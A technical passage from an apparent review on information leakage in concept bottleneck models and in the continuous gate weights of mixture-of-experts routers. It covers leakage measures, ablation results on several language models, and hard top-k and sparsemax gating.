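A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. Accuracy with the yes-or-no values also improves but levels off at 78%, while accuracy with the soft scores keeps rising. The yes-or-no values improve because many meaningless answers together can also identify an image, which is a problem for hard gating too. The concepts were less varied than "random" suggests, because every coefficient lay between 0 and 1, so each concept roughly measured how much ink the image contained.

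Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, found a similar effect with CLIP, a pretrained network that places images and phrases in a common 512-dimensional space. They scored photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten object classes, by their similarity to phrases drawn at random from a dictionary. A linear classifier using 64 of these scores identified the object 90% of the time, compared with about 95% for one using all 512 of the image's coordinates. With 60 phrases, accuracy was 89.2% for random phrases and 90.9% for phrases that a language model suggested for the task. Meaning mattered more for distinguishing 200 bird species, where accuracy was 52.2% with 400 random phrases and 65.1% with 400 suitable ones. The results show that a bottleneck can be accurate even when the names of its scores are irrelevant to the task, but they don't separate the magnitude channel from the selection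 channel, because Wang and Paschke did not round the scores.

### Averaging lets the information back in

Rounding the scores removed the leak in the blob and parity tests, but it also discarded the model's confidence, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset to show this, in which the points for one task label came from overlapping clusters where the concept was impossible to determine. Uncertainty about the concept was therefore good evidence for the label. Rounded scores reached only 52% there.

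Monte Carlo dropout was an attempt to stop the leak while keeping the uncertainty. It runs the concept network many times on the same input, switching off a random set of units each time, and averages the outputs. It can average either the soft probabilities or the yes-or-no votes obtained by rounding each run's output first.

| Dataset | Soft score | Rounded score | Average of soft scores | Average of rounded votes |
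|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the label | 85.6% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 49.7% |
| Concept never true | 98.1% | 47.4% | 97.9% | 48.7% |
| Uncertainty informative | 99.7% | 51.9% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| Digit parity | 67.3% | 50.5% | 64.9% | 50.2% |

Averaging soft probabilities lets nearly all the leaked information through. Dropout changes each run's probability only a little, so the mean over many runs still falls as the input moves away from the surface. A vote depends only on which side of the surface the input is on, so when the input is far from the surface, all the votes agree and their average is exactly zero or one.

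Votes can split when an input is close enough to the surface for dropout to move it across, so the vote share still depends on distance in that narrow region. The vote share is also a real number that a later network takes as input. In the third dataset, it raised accuracy from 52% to 95%, and if we separate selection from magnitude, that gain belongs to the magnitude channel. Lockhart and colleagues welcome the vote share because it reflects uncertainty about the concept. Whether information in a gate's exact value counts as a leak therefore depends on what the value is intended to mean.

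### When training pays for the extra information

The concept networks in the parity and blob experiments received no gradient from the task, so their leakage was incidental. In joint training, the task gradient also increases leakage whenever leakage lowers the task error.

Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to say whether at least two of them were. They gave one model only two concept scores, labelled for x and y, and trained it jointly on the concepts and the task. When x and y have the same sign, their true labels determine the answer. When the signs differ, which happens half the time, the answer depends on z, so the best possible accuracy from the two true labels is 75%. The best possible AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative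 one, is 0.875. An ordinary network trained on the true labels reached 0.875, and the jointly trained model reached 0.999.

The two scores had also come to carry information about the missing third concept. In the models that best balanced concept prediction and task performance, each score still predicted its own concept well, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. But each also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, where an unrelated score would get 0.5. An auditor who compared the scores with their labels would have found them accurate. Adding a third, unlabelled score to hold the missing concept did not help, because it did not reliably align with z across training runs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, considers this kind of leakage worth having when the list of concepts is incomplete.

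*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) plots how one score can carry both its own concept and other information. The model had to predict whether at least one of two concepts was true. With moderate weight on the concept error (λ = 1), the values of the first score formed extra groups according to the second concept and the answer. Rounding at one half hid these groups, and concept accuracy was essentially the same as in a model with no leakage. At λ = 0.01, the score's distribution looked more like that of the answer than that of its own concept. Across several datasets, leakage fell as λ rose but settled at a minimum above zero. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

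The concept network can pass the extra information to its reader in a private code. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested for such a code by pairing the concept network from one training run with the reader from another. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes and five classes, lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 reduced accuracy before the swap only from 100% to 99.6%, but it reduced agreement with the true concepts from 98.5% to 51.6%, about chance for a yes-or-no concept. After the swap, accuracy was 100% at λ = 1 and 20.5% at λ = 0.01, so at the lower value each run had produced a code that other readers couldn't use. The rounded concepts were also wrong at λ = 0.01, so the code was not confined to the magnitudes.

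With λ = 1, the swap lowered accuracy by only half a point on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. That makes private codes unlikely there, but the test would miss incidental leakage. Networks trained on the same images and concept labels may encode similar distances, which a reader from another run could use just as well.

### How much each cause contributes

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted arthritis grades from knee x-rays using each of ten clinical concepts on its own. The root-mean-square error was 0.59 to 0.80 when the predictor received the true concept value, 0.56 to 0.76 with sequential training, and 0.44 to 0.50 with joint training.

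Margeloiu and colleagues judged the sequential results similar to those from the true concepts, and reasoned that sequential training does not reward the concept network for encoding anything extra. But the sequential model did better than the true value on nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, even though its concept predictions contained mistakes. Averaged over the ten, the error was 0.69 with the true concept, 0.64 with sequential training and 0.47 with joint training. About a fifth of the improvement came with sequential training, in which the task does not influence the concept network, and the rest came with joint training. The concepts were graded, so some of that fifth may come from legitimate detail about severity that a coarse clinical grade leaves out.

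In the parity experiment, concept scores leaked information even though no gradient ran from the task to the concepts. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because it has no such gradient.

On the bird photographs, incidental leakage was much larger. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained scores on concept labels alone and found that a linear reader could identify the species from those scores 72% of the time. The best classifier given each image's true concept labels reached about 37%, which isn't a strict ceiling because those labels are noisy. Part of the reason for the gap is that the training labels assign every photograph of a species the same 112 values, even for attributes the photograph doesn't show, so learning the concepts partly means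 learning the species. Saralajew and colleagues also restricted a model to small patches of the image, which lowered species accuracy to 43%. Adding joint training to this model raised species accuracy to 55% and cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

Most of that species information was in the pattern of yes and no, since rounding the scores barely changed the 72%. In a standard jointly trained model, rounding lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when training used species-wide labels and by 5.1 points when it used labels for each image. The 112 yes-or-no answers can identify a bird without the decimals. In the parity experiment, the two answers never changed, so only the decimals could carry information. The digit and blob results are therefore clearer evidence that a magnitude channel exists. The bird results suggest that it may add little when the selection channel already carries a lot of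 information.

### What carries over to gates

The distance mechanism applies to a typical router almost word for word. If two experts have scores w_A·x and w_B·x, a softmax at temperature one gives expert A the weight

g_A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_A − w_B)·x))

This is the formula for a concept probability, with w_A − w_B in place of w. The two experts tie on the router's decision surface, and the weight encodes how far the input lies from that surface. In the earlier example, the weights of 0.73 and 0.95 came from score differences of 1 and 3, so the second input was three times as far from the surface. A later network receives that distance unless something removes it.

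In these experiments, concept labels pulled each score towards zero or one and provided an outside standard for judging whether a score carried too much information. Most routers have no such labels. Nothing in their training ties a weight of 0.73 to a stated meaning, so it makes little sense to ask whether the weight departs from its meaning. We can still ask how much information the weight adds to the selection.

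The trees in *Concept Flow Models* are closer to a router in this respect. Each branching point is a softmax over the branches below it, with a learned temperature and weights trained only on class labels. The model multiplies the branch probabilities along each path, so their exact values affect its answer. Wang and Paschke measured the tree's accuracy with random concepts, but not what information the probabilities carried beyond which branch was most likely.

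A router also differs from a concept bottleneck in the information that reaches the later network. In the parity experiment, the second network received only two numbers, so its 69% accuracy showed both that the numbers contained information about parity and that a network could use it. In a language model, the residual stream carries the token's own representation past the experts. Later layers can often compute facts about the input from that representation, so recovering them from a gate may be unnecessary.

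## Measuring the information in gate values, and results for trained routers

In the digit-parity experiment, an accuracy of 69%, where guessing would give 50%, showed that concept scores leaked. But accuracy doesn't measure a leak in bits and is hard to compare between tasks. Several groups have since proposed measures of leakage for concept bottleneck models. With one change, most of these measures also work for a router, though nobody seems to have applied them to a large one.

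### Information beyond the annotated concept

The most direct measure is the conditional mutual information that Ragkousis and Parbhoo used in 2024 to define leakage:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

It is zero when the soft scores ĉ add no information about the label y beyond what the annotated concepts c provide. Computing it exactly would require the true probability of every label for every combination of scores and concepts, so in practice people estimate it.

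Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees. They grow a tree on the annotated yes-or-no concepts until it can't usefully divide the examples any further without making a group too small. Each final group is a leaf. They then check whether the soft scores of the concepts on the path to a leaf can split it again, with the same minimum group size. If a score splits leaf s into s1 and s2, the leakage at that leaf is roughly the information gain:

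H(y in s) − [share in s1 × H(y in s1) + share in s2 × H(y in s2)]

Suppose a leaf holds 100 x-rays that all show bone spurs, 50 from mild cases and 50 from severe ones. A cut at a spur score of 0.93 puts 40 severe and 10 mild cases on one side, and 10 severe and 40 mild cases on the other. Uncertainty about the grade falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the leak is about 0.28 bits. An auditor also learns which patients the leak affects.

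This estimate of the leak can be too low because a single cut discards most of a score's detail. It can also be too high, since the best of many possible cuts will separate the examples in a small leaf somewhat by chance. A leaf also fixes only the concepts on its path, so some of the gain may be information that other annotated concepts already contain.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the same quantity with two classifiers. One predicts the label from c, and the other predicts it from c and ĉ together. A classifier's average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer, is an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. The leakage estimate is therefore

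(log loss using c) − (log loss using c and ĉ)

No classifier can do better on average than the true probabilities, so each loss tends to exceed the entropy it estimates. A poor classifier on c makes the estimated leak too large, and a poor classifier on c and ĉ makes it too small. The estimate can even be negative, although the true value cannot.

Makonnen and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which some input features determined the concepts and the others leaked into the scores. As they moved features from the leaking group to the concept group, the estimates generally fell, as expected. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, showed this trend most reliably, while random forests often gave negative values. These tests checked whether the estimates moved in the right direction, not whether they matched a known number of bits, so they support using the method to compare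 models more than to give an absolute figure.

### Subtracting what the concept should carry

Parisini and colleagues compare two ordinary mutual informations instead. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y))

It measures how much more the learned score reveals about the label than the true concept does, as a fraction of the label's uncertainty. Their interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

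ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

This detects, for example, a wing-colour score that is more closely associated with beak shape than wing colour itself is in real birds. In both cases, the whole-model figure is an average over concepts.

CTL and ICL can detect differences between models that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the task with 100% accuracy. They then gave each model's reader the true concepts in place of the learned concept values. One reader matched a reader trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. CTL and ICL were higher for the model whose reader fell short.

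Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. The Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure from 2023, is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from another concept's score. Its correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and it was clearly non-zero even for models that round their concepts and learn them without the task.

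CTL has a blind spot, however, which follows from expanding the joint information I(ĉ_i,c_i;y) in its two possible orders:

I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y) = I(ĉ_i;y|c_i) − I(c_i;y|ĉ_i)

The first term on the right is the leak as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it. The second is the label information in the true concept that the score loses through mistakes. If a score leaks 0.08 bits but its mistakes lose 0.10 bits, the difference is −0.02 bits and CTL is zero. A leak can therefore go undetected when the concept predictor is inaccurate.

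Replacing negative values with zero also causes an error in the other direction. If a model leaks nothing, the estimates scatter around zero, and setting the negative ones to zero makes the average positive. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.02, that average is about 0.008.

CTL and ICL also miss information carried only by a combination of scores. Suppose two scores are each 0.90 or 0.97 at random, and the label is 1 exactly when they match. Neither score alone helps predict the label or the other score, but the two together determine the label.

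### Testing the least relevant concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, build a measure on an idea close to the parity experiment, which is that concepts irrelevant to a task shouldn't help with it. They sort the k concepts by how strongly each true concept correlates with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ predicted concepts, then compare their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms):

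gap_ℓ = F1(predicted concepts) − F1(true concepts)

LEAK = (1/kZ) × [max(gap_1, 0) + … + max(gap_k, 0)]

Z is one minus the average F1 score from the true concepts, and it keeps the maximum LEAK score at one. A high score means supposedly irrelevant concepts predict the label better than their true values could.

LEAK takes little compute and needs no estimate of mutual information, but its linear classifiers can't detect every code. They would miss the matching scores in the last example. The sorting has a similar weakness, because a concept uncorrelated with the label may still determine it in combination with another concept. F1 also isn't measured in bits, so a LEAK score of 0.2 on one task doesn't mean the same amount of information as 0.2 on another.

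### Why exact values are hard to measure

Mutual information is fairly easy to estimate when both variables have a few possible values and there is plenty of data, because one can count how often each combination occurs. This is harder with continuous gate values, which may never repeat. If 1,000 inputs produce 1,000 different gate values, each value occurs with only one label, so gate values would appear to determine labels perfectly even if the two were unrelated.

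Sorting the weights into bins reduces the problem. But with 100 bins, 1,000 inputs and a balanced yes-or-no label, a weight that carries no information will still appear to carry about 0.07 bits. Wider bins reduce this error, but they may put 0.90 and 0.97 in the same bin and hide a real signal.

Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which doesn't require sorting the data into bins. For each data point, it finds the distance to a nearby neighbour in both variables at once, then counts how many points lie within that distance on each variable separately. If the variables are closely related, the neighbour is near and the counts are small.

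The bias of these estimators changes with the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues don't subtract an estimate for a single yes-or-no concept from an estimate for a long vector, because the two biases wouldn't cancel. The problem would be worse for a router. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, uses eight routed experts in each of 40 layers, so a full record for one token contains 320 weights.

ICL divides by the entropy of the learned scores. The usual formula for the entropy of a continuous variable gives zero or a negative number for any score confined between 0 and 1, so the ICL result depends on how the software computes entropy.

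### From a concept score to a gate

To apply these measures to a router, we can replace the annotated concept c with the selection S. This makes the subtraction simpler. S is a function of the gate values G, so G can't have lost any information that S contains, and the term that let mistakes hide a leak in CTL disappears:

I(Y;G|S) = I(Y;G) − I(Y;S)

G should be the weights that the layer applies. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) notes that when a router renormalises, the task loss depends on the router only through the rescaled weights of the selected experts. Estimating from the raw scores would count information that those weights don't contain.

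For a router, the two-classifier method trains both classifiers on logged routing data. One predicts Y from the selection alone, and the other from the selection and the exact weights. The difference between their log losses on new inputs estimates how much information about Y the magnitude channel carries.

Both readers need to use the selection well. If the reader given only the selection is weak, the reader given the weights may do better only because the weights contain the same information in a form that is easier to use. A useful control is to shuffle the weights among inputs with the same selection and retrain the reader that uses them. The shuffled weights carry no information about the label beyond the selection, so any remaining gain over the selection-only reader is an artefact.

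This control is difficult with large routers. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256, so even in one layer, few tokens will share an exact selection. Grouping tokens by their top expert alone would give larger groups, but some of the information attributed to gate magnitudes would then come from which other experts were selected. The control is much easier to apply to the 2023 model Mixtral, which has 28 possible selections per layer.

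### Changing the weights inside a working network

A reader trained on a log can't show whether the network uses the gate weights. There are three simple ways to test this, all of which change the weights while the network runs and leave the selection alone.

The bluntest method is to replace the weights with constants, such as the average weights for each selection, so that they carry no information within any selection. Rounding the weights to a few levels is gentler and shows how small a difference between weights matters. Rounding to the nearest tenth keeps 0.90 and 0.97 distinct (0.9 and 1.0), while rounding to the nearest quarter turns both into 1.0. Shuffling the weights among inputs with the same selection keeps every weight realistic but breaks its connection with the input.

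All three can harm a network for reasons unrelated to information. Later layers were trained on outputs of a certain size and mixture, and a changed weight may produce outputs that did not occur in training. The drop in performance then reflects both the missing information and the unfamiliar inputs.

Chen and Yao measured how large the second drawback can be. They cut Qwen3.6 from eight experts per token to four and tested it on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With the usual renormalisation, accuracy fell from 81.65% to 77.00%. Losing four experts may explain only part of the drop, because renormalising over four experts instead of eight also gives each remaining one a larger weight than it had in training.

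When Chen and Yao kept the same four experts but divided their weights by the total for the top 16, accuracy was 81.30%, statistically indistinguishable from the original. The scale of the output accounted for more than nine-tenths of the apparent loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same correction reduced the accuracy loss from 6.6 points to 0.6.

Retraining the network after the change would let it adapt to the new weights, but would only show whether a network can do without the magnitude channel. The retrained network may learn to put the missing information in its selections or elsewhere, so a full recovery wouldn't show that the original network had ignored the weights. Ablation without retraining shows how far the existing network relies on the channel, though with some contamination from other effects of the change.

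Shuffling allows a partial correction without retraining. An experimenter could shuffle weights among inputs that share both a selection and a label, which gives each input another input's weights but keeps all the information about the label. Shuffling across labels as well would remove that information. If the second shuffle does more damage, that is some evidence that the network uses the label information in the weights. It isn't conclusive, because inputs with the same label also tend to be more alike, so swapping their weights is less disruptive.

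The result also depends on which score is used. When Chen and Yao used six experts, the scaling with the best perplexity scored 1.1 points lower on MMLU than the original model, a significant difference. A scaling with slightly worse perplexity showed no detectable drop on MMLU.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few tokens. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested removing the highest-weighted experts from OLMoE, a small open model that uses eight experts per token. Removing the top seven raised the median loss by less than 0.02 nats in every layer tested (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But in the final layer, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats for the worst-affected 5% of tokens. An average over ordinary text could easily miss an information channel that matters for a few tokens.

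### The choice of experts against their weights

Chen and Yao's September 2026 ablation is the clearest published comparison of selection and magnitude in a large language model. Every test kept eight experts active. The ablation tested experts picked uniformly at random, in addition to the equal weights and sampled experts already described. An appendix repeats the tests on WikiText, a dataset of Wikipedia text, using Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a model from another family that selects 8 of 128 experts.

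| Change to the router | Qwen3.6, Wikipedia | Qwen3.6, Python code | Gemma 4, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chosen experts, weight them equally | +49.7% | +20.3% | +34.4% |
| Sample experts from the router's probabilities | +310% | +135% | +218% |
| Pick experts uniformly at random | +1667% | +623% | +2436% |

The figures are percentage increases in perplexity. Chen and Yao conclude from those for Qwen3.6 that selection matters roughly six times as much as weighting. But perplexity is an exponential of the average loss, so percentages exaggerate the larger effects. On Wikipedia, equal weights increase the loss by 0.58 bits per token and sampled experts increase it by 2.04, a ratio of about 3.5. On code, the increases are 0.27 and 1.23 bits, a ratio of about 4.6. The choice of experts still matters more in both cases, but an increase of 0.58 bits per token is serious for a language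 model.

The ablation shows that these models use gate magnitudes, but not that the magnitudes carry a hidden signal about the task. For example, a router might always give weights of 0.7 and 0.3 when it selects experts A and B. Weighting them equally could do a lot of harm, because the network learned to rely on a 70:30 mixture. But the weights never vary for a given selection, so they carry no information that the selection doesn't, and I(Y;G|S) is zero.

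Some of the damage in Qwen3.6 is probably of this kind. The router's top expert receives on average about a quarter of the total weight after renormalisation, and equal weighting cuts that to an eighth. Replacing each weight with the average for its rank would preserve the typical mixture and might do much less damage, but Chen and Yao don't report that test.

Another of their results distinguishes even more clearly between how a model uses the weights and how much information they carry. They ran Qwen3.6 with six experts and no renormalisation, so the weights kept their small raw values. The six weights then carry more information than renormalised ones, because their sum can vary from token to token. Yet perplexity rose by 356%, compared with 4% for six experts with normal renormalisation. The later layers needed outputs of the right size, and the extra information did not compensate for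 the wrong scale. In Gemma 4, the same change raised perplexity by only 0.7%, so sensitivity to the scale of the weights varies a lot between models.

Equal weighting also leaves the shared-expert gate in Qwen3.6 unchanged. Each layer has a shared expert that runs on every token alongside the routed experts, and a learned gate scales its output. Because the shared expert always runs, any information the gate carries is in its magnitude. The gate's average value is 0.151 in layers with one type of attention and 0.178 in layers with the other, and it reaches 0.405 in the last layer. The gate's information depends on how much its value varies from token to token, which these averages don't measure.

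### Router scores and the expert's response

Even constant weights may not remove all the information the router's score carries about a token, because the selected expert may respond more strongly when the score is higher. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) calls this relationship geometric coupling and attributes it to how routers and experts learn.

A router computes its score for expert i as r_i·x, where r_i is a trained vector and x represents the token. Inside the expert, each neuron begins with a similar product w·x. When the network trains on a token that goes to expert i, the gradients for these two vectors are

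gradient for r_i = γx and gradient for w = δx

The multipliers γ and δ differ, but both gradients lie along x. After many tokens, each vector is roughly a weighted sum of the same inputs, so a token that matches one tends to produce a strong response from the other. (The common AdamW training method rescales the updates, which makes the alignment likely but not certain.)

Ahrac and colleagues tested this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each selected expert, they compared the router's score with the size of the expert's preactivations, the values its neurons compute before applying a nonlinear function. In all three models, the typical size increased with the score for both of the expert's sets of input neurons, called gate and up neurons.

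The pattern was less consistent between selected and unselected experts. In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly in every layer, in both the gate and up neurons. In Qwen3, this held for the gate neurons in all 48 layers but for the up neurons in only 13. In DeepSeek, there was a clear difference in the up neurons and almost none in the gate neurons.

They also tested whether this shared direction affects OLMoE's predictions. In one layer at a time, they removed the component of each expert's input along its router vector, while keeping the selection and the weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction did, and in the remaining layer the loss fell slightly. There was only one layer where removing the router direction did the most damage of the 33 directions tested, so it is important, but other directions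 are too.

These results make the tests described above harder to interpret. Setting all the weights to a constant closes the magnitude channel, but the strength of the expert's response may still reflect the score, so later layers could receive similar information by another route. Shuffling has the opposite problem because it pairs a strong response with a weight from a token that produced a weak one, a combination that would have been rare in training.

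Ahrac and colleagues also built a router with no trained weights, which scores a token for each expert by its similarity to the average of the tokens that expert has received. Its perplexity in training was 2.6% worse than that of a learned router. This suggests that much of the information in a learned score is about how typical the token is for that expert. In that respect, a learned score resembles the concept scores that recorded an image's distance from a decision surface.

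The training method affects how distinct these scores are. Many developers add a loss that penalises the router for overusing some experts, and this loss updates every expert's router vector on every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models with one billion parameters. The average cosine similarity between router vectors was about 0.6 with the balancing loss, and between 0.13 and 0.32 with a method that balances the load without such a loss. Softmax weights depend only on differences between scores, so the weights may carry less information when the vectors are more alike, but Ahrac and colleagues didn't measure this.

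### Leaving the weights out of the analysis

Another way to look for a contribution from magnitudes is to remove them from an analysis and see whether its findings change. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, did this in November 2026 while studying which neurons matter for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They score a neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, which includes the router's weight p:

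importance = √(sum over tokens of (p × activation)²) × length of the neuron's output vector

They took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six models. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The difference persisted in every model when they removed p from the formula but still counted only the tokens that reached each expert. At selection rates of 6.25% and 12.5%, the overlap was then 68% to 81% within domains and 19% to 37% between them. Experts that held more of a domain's neurons still tended to receive more of its tokens, and this correlation was slightly stronger without p.

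Zhou and colleagues still found specialisation by domain when they removed the gate weights from their importance score. The network itself kept the weights, so it still multiplied each expert's output by its weight, and this affected the activations in later layers. The result shows that the domain can be detected without including the weights in the score, but it doesn't show whether the weights carry further information or whether later layers use it.

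### The missing estimate

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated I(Y;G|S) for a large language model's router. The closest work measures either the selections alone or the selections and magnitudes together.

*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that a classifier can identify the type of task from a summary of how often a model used each expert. This implies that the selections contain information about the task, but the paper states that it doesn't estimate the mutual information directly. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) estimates entropy and mutual information for the sets of experts selected in different layers, but doesn't include the experts' weights.

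In 2024, *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free* joined the routing weights from all layers into one vector and used it to represent the meaning of a text. That vector contains the weights' magnitudes, but it also shows which experts the router favoured. The 2026 work on expert selections found that the selections alone reveal a great deal about the text, so the 2024 method's success can't be credited to the exact values.

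A first estimate wouldn't need a very large experiment. Logging 100,000 tokens in one layer of Mixtral would give an average of about 3,600 tokens for each of the 28 possible selections. That should be enough to train the two readers on a simple label, such as the language of the text, and to run the shuffled control.

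## Hard top-k gating: what it removes and what it leaves

Mixtral and most other large mixture-of-experts language models use hard top-k gating, which sets every gate except the k largest to exactly zero. In its usual form, hard gating makes only the selection of experts discrete, because the k remaining gates are still real numbers.

### The algorithm

For one token in one layer, the calculation has six steps.

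1. The router computes a score s_i for each of the N experts.
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights p_i that sum to one.
3. The layer keeps the k largest weights and sets the others to zero.
4. Many models then renormalise, dividing each kept weight by the sum of the kept weights.
5. Each selected expert processes the token, and the layer multiplies its output by its weight.
6. The layer adds up the k results.

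The table follows two inputs through a layer with four experts and k = 2.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B, C and D | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 3, 0, −1, −2 |
| Softmax weights | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 |
| After selection | 0.64, 0.24, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.05, 0, 0 |
| After renormalisation | 0.73, 0.27, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0 |
| Selected experts | A and B | A and B |

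Expert A gets weights of 0.73 and 0.95, the same as in the earlier two-expert example, because renormalisation cancels the softmax's denominator, so the scores of C and D no longer affect them.

Top-k gating discards much of the softmax weight. In a one-billion-parameter model with 27 experts per layer, *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* found that the 25 unselected experts held 66% of it on average. Later layers never receive those 25 values, but they still receive the proportion between the two selected experts' weights, and that one real number is enough for a magnitude channel.

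### The top-1 dilemma

With k = 1, renormalisation would close the channel completely, but it would also stop the router from learning the task. Let j be the selected expert. If the layer multiplies by the softmax weight, its output is p_j E_j(x), and a small increase in the score s_j changes the output at the rate

p_j (1 − p_j) E_j(x)

At a weight of 0.73, the derivative of the weighted output with respect to the score is about 0.20 times the expert's output, so training on the task error can adjust the score. The weight also scales the expert's output by different amounts for different inputs, such as 0.73 for one and 0.95 for another, so the output's magnitude can still carry information.

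When k is one and the layer renormalises, the weight is p_j / p_j = 1 for every input. A small change in the score then doesn't change the weight, so the router gets no gradient from the task loss. A load-balancing loss may still train the router, but only to spread tokens evenly over the experts. *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) renormalises only when k is two or more, and keeps p_j when k is one to preserve a differentiable path from the task loss to the router.

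Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, trace the problem to the derivative of the layer's output, which has two parts:

change in output = change through the weights, with the selection fixed + change through the selection

As with an argmax, the gradient through the selection is zero except at ties, and ordinary training ignores it. A top-k router can therefore learn from the task error which experts to select only through the exact weights. A designer who fixes the weights at one to close the magnitude channel also removes the training signal for selection, unless something like a straight-through estimator replaces it.

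Shazeer and colleagues, who introduced the weighting in 2017, conjectured that even with the weight left in, a router needed at least two experts per example in order to compare them (*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, 2022). This was reasonable because, with two experts A and B and renormalised weights, raising A's score changes the output in proportion to the difference between their outputs, E_A − E_B, so the gradient compares the two. With one expert, the gradient indicates only whether more or less of that expert's output would reduce the error. Top-1 routing nevertheless gave competitive results in 2021, and later work confirmed them.

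Another way to avoid the dilemma is to train with soft weights and switch to hard ones afterwards. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses this approach with experts that reconstruct an input from a compressed version of it. During training, the model mixes all the experts' outputs by their softmax weights. At inference, it runs only the top expert, with a weight of 1. This closes the magnitude channel in the finished model, but the experts learned their outputs as parts of a mixture. If the softmax gave two experts 0.6 and 0.4 on some input, the top expert's output alone may be wrong. According to the paper, training should produce confident selections, which would keep the mismatch small, but a softmax doesn't guarantee confident selections.

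### Functions that reach exactly zero

Hard top-k uses the same number of experts for easy and difficult tokens, which *SoftMoE* (Zasada, Struski and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of the method's limitations. Replacing the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros might fix this. It might also make some gates truly discrete, because an expert's weight is exactly one when all the other weights are zero.

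Sparsemax is the simplest of these functions. It subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. For two experts whose scores differ by g, the weights are (1 + g)/2 and (1 − g)/2 when g is below 1, and exactly one and zero when g is 1 or more. In two related functions, 1.5-entmax and 2-normmax, the weights follow curves instead of straight lines, and the lower weight reaches zero at gaps of 2 and 1 respectively. The table gives the lower-scoring expert's weight when no third expert has a positive weight.

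| Gap between the scores | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | 2-normmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.311 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.169 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-expert inputs with weights of 0.73 and 0.95 had score gaps of 1 and 3. Sparsemax would give expert A a weight of exactly one on both, so the weight's magnitude would no longer distinguish the inputs. The gradient would also vanish, since beyond the threshold a small change in either score leaves the weights at one and zero. The top-1 dilemma therefore recurs for every token whose gap is large enough.

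*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, from October 2026, reports what happens when routers train with these functions. It compares top-2 language models that differ only in the function, each trained on ten billion tokens. These are the results for the models with one billion parameters:

| Function | Validation loss (nats) | Tokens for which one expert has all the weight |
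|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.232 | 0% |
| 1.5-entmax | 3.240 | 0.05% |
| Sparsemax | 3.242 | 6.9% |
| 2-normmax | 3.244 | 21.3% |

The losses differ by at most 0.012, and each comes from a single training run, so they don't establish a ranking. The exact zeros don't seem to raise the loss much at this scale, but they also do little to limit the magnitude channel, because even with 2-normmax, nearly four-fifths of tokens get a continuous mixture of two experts.

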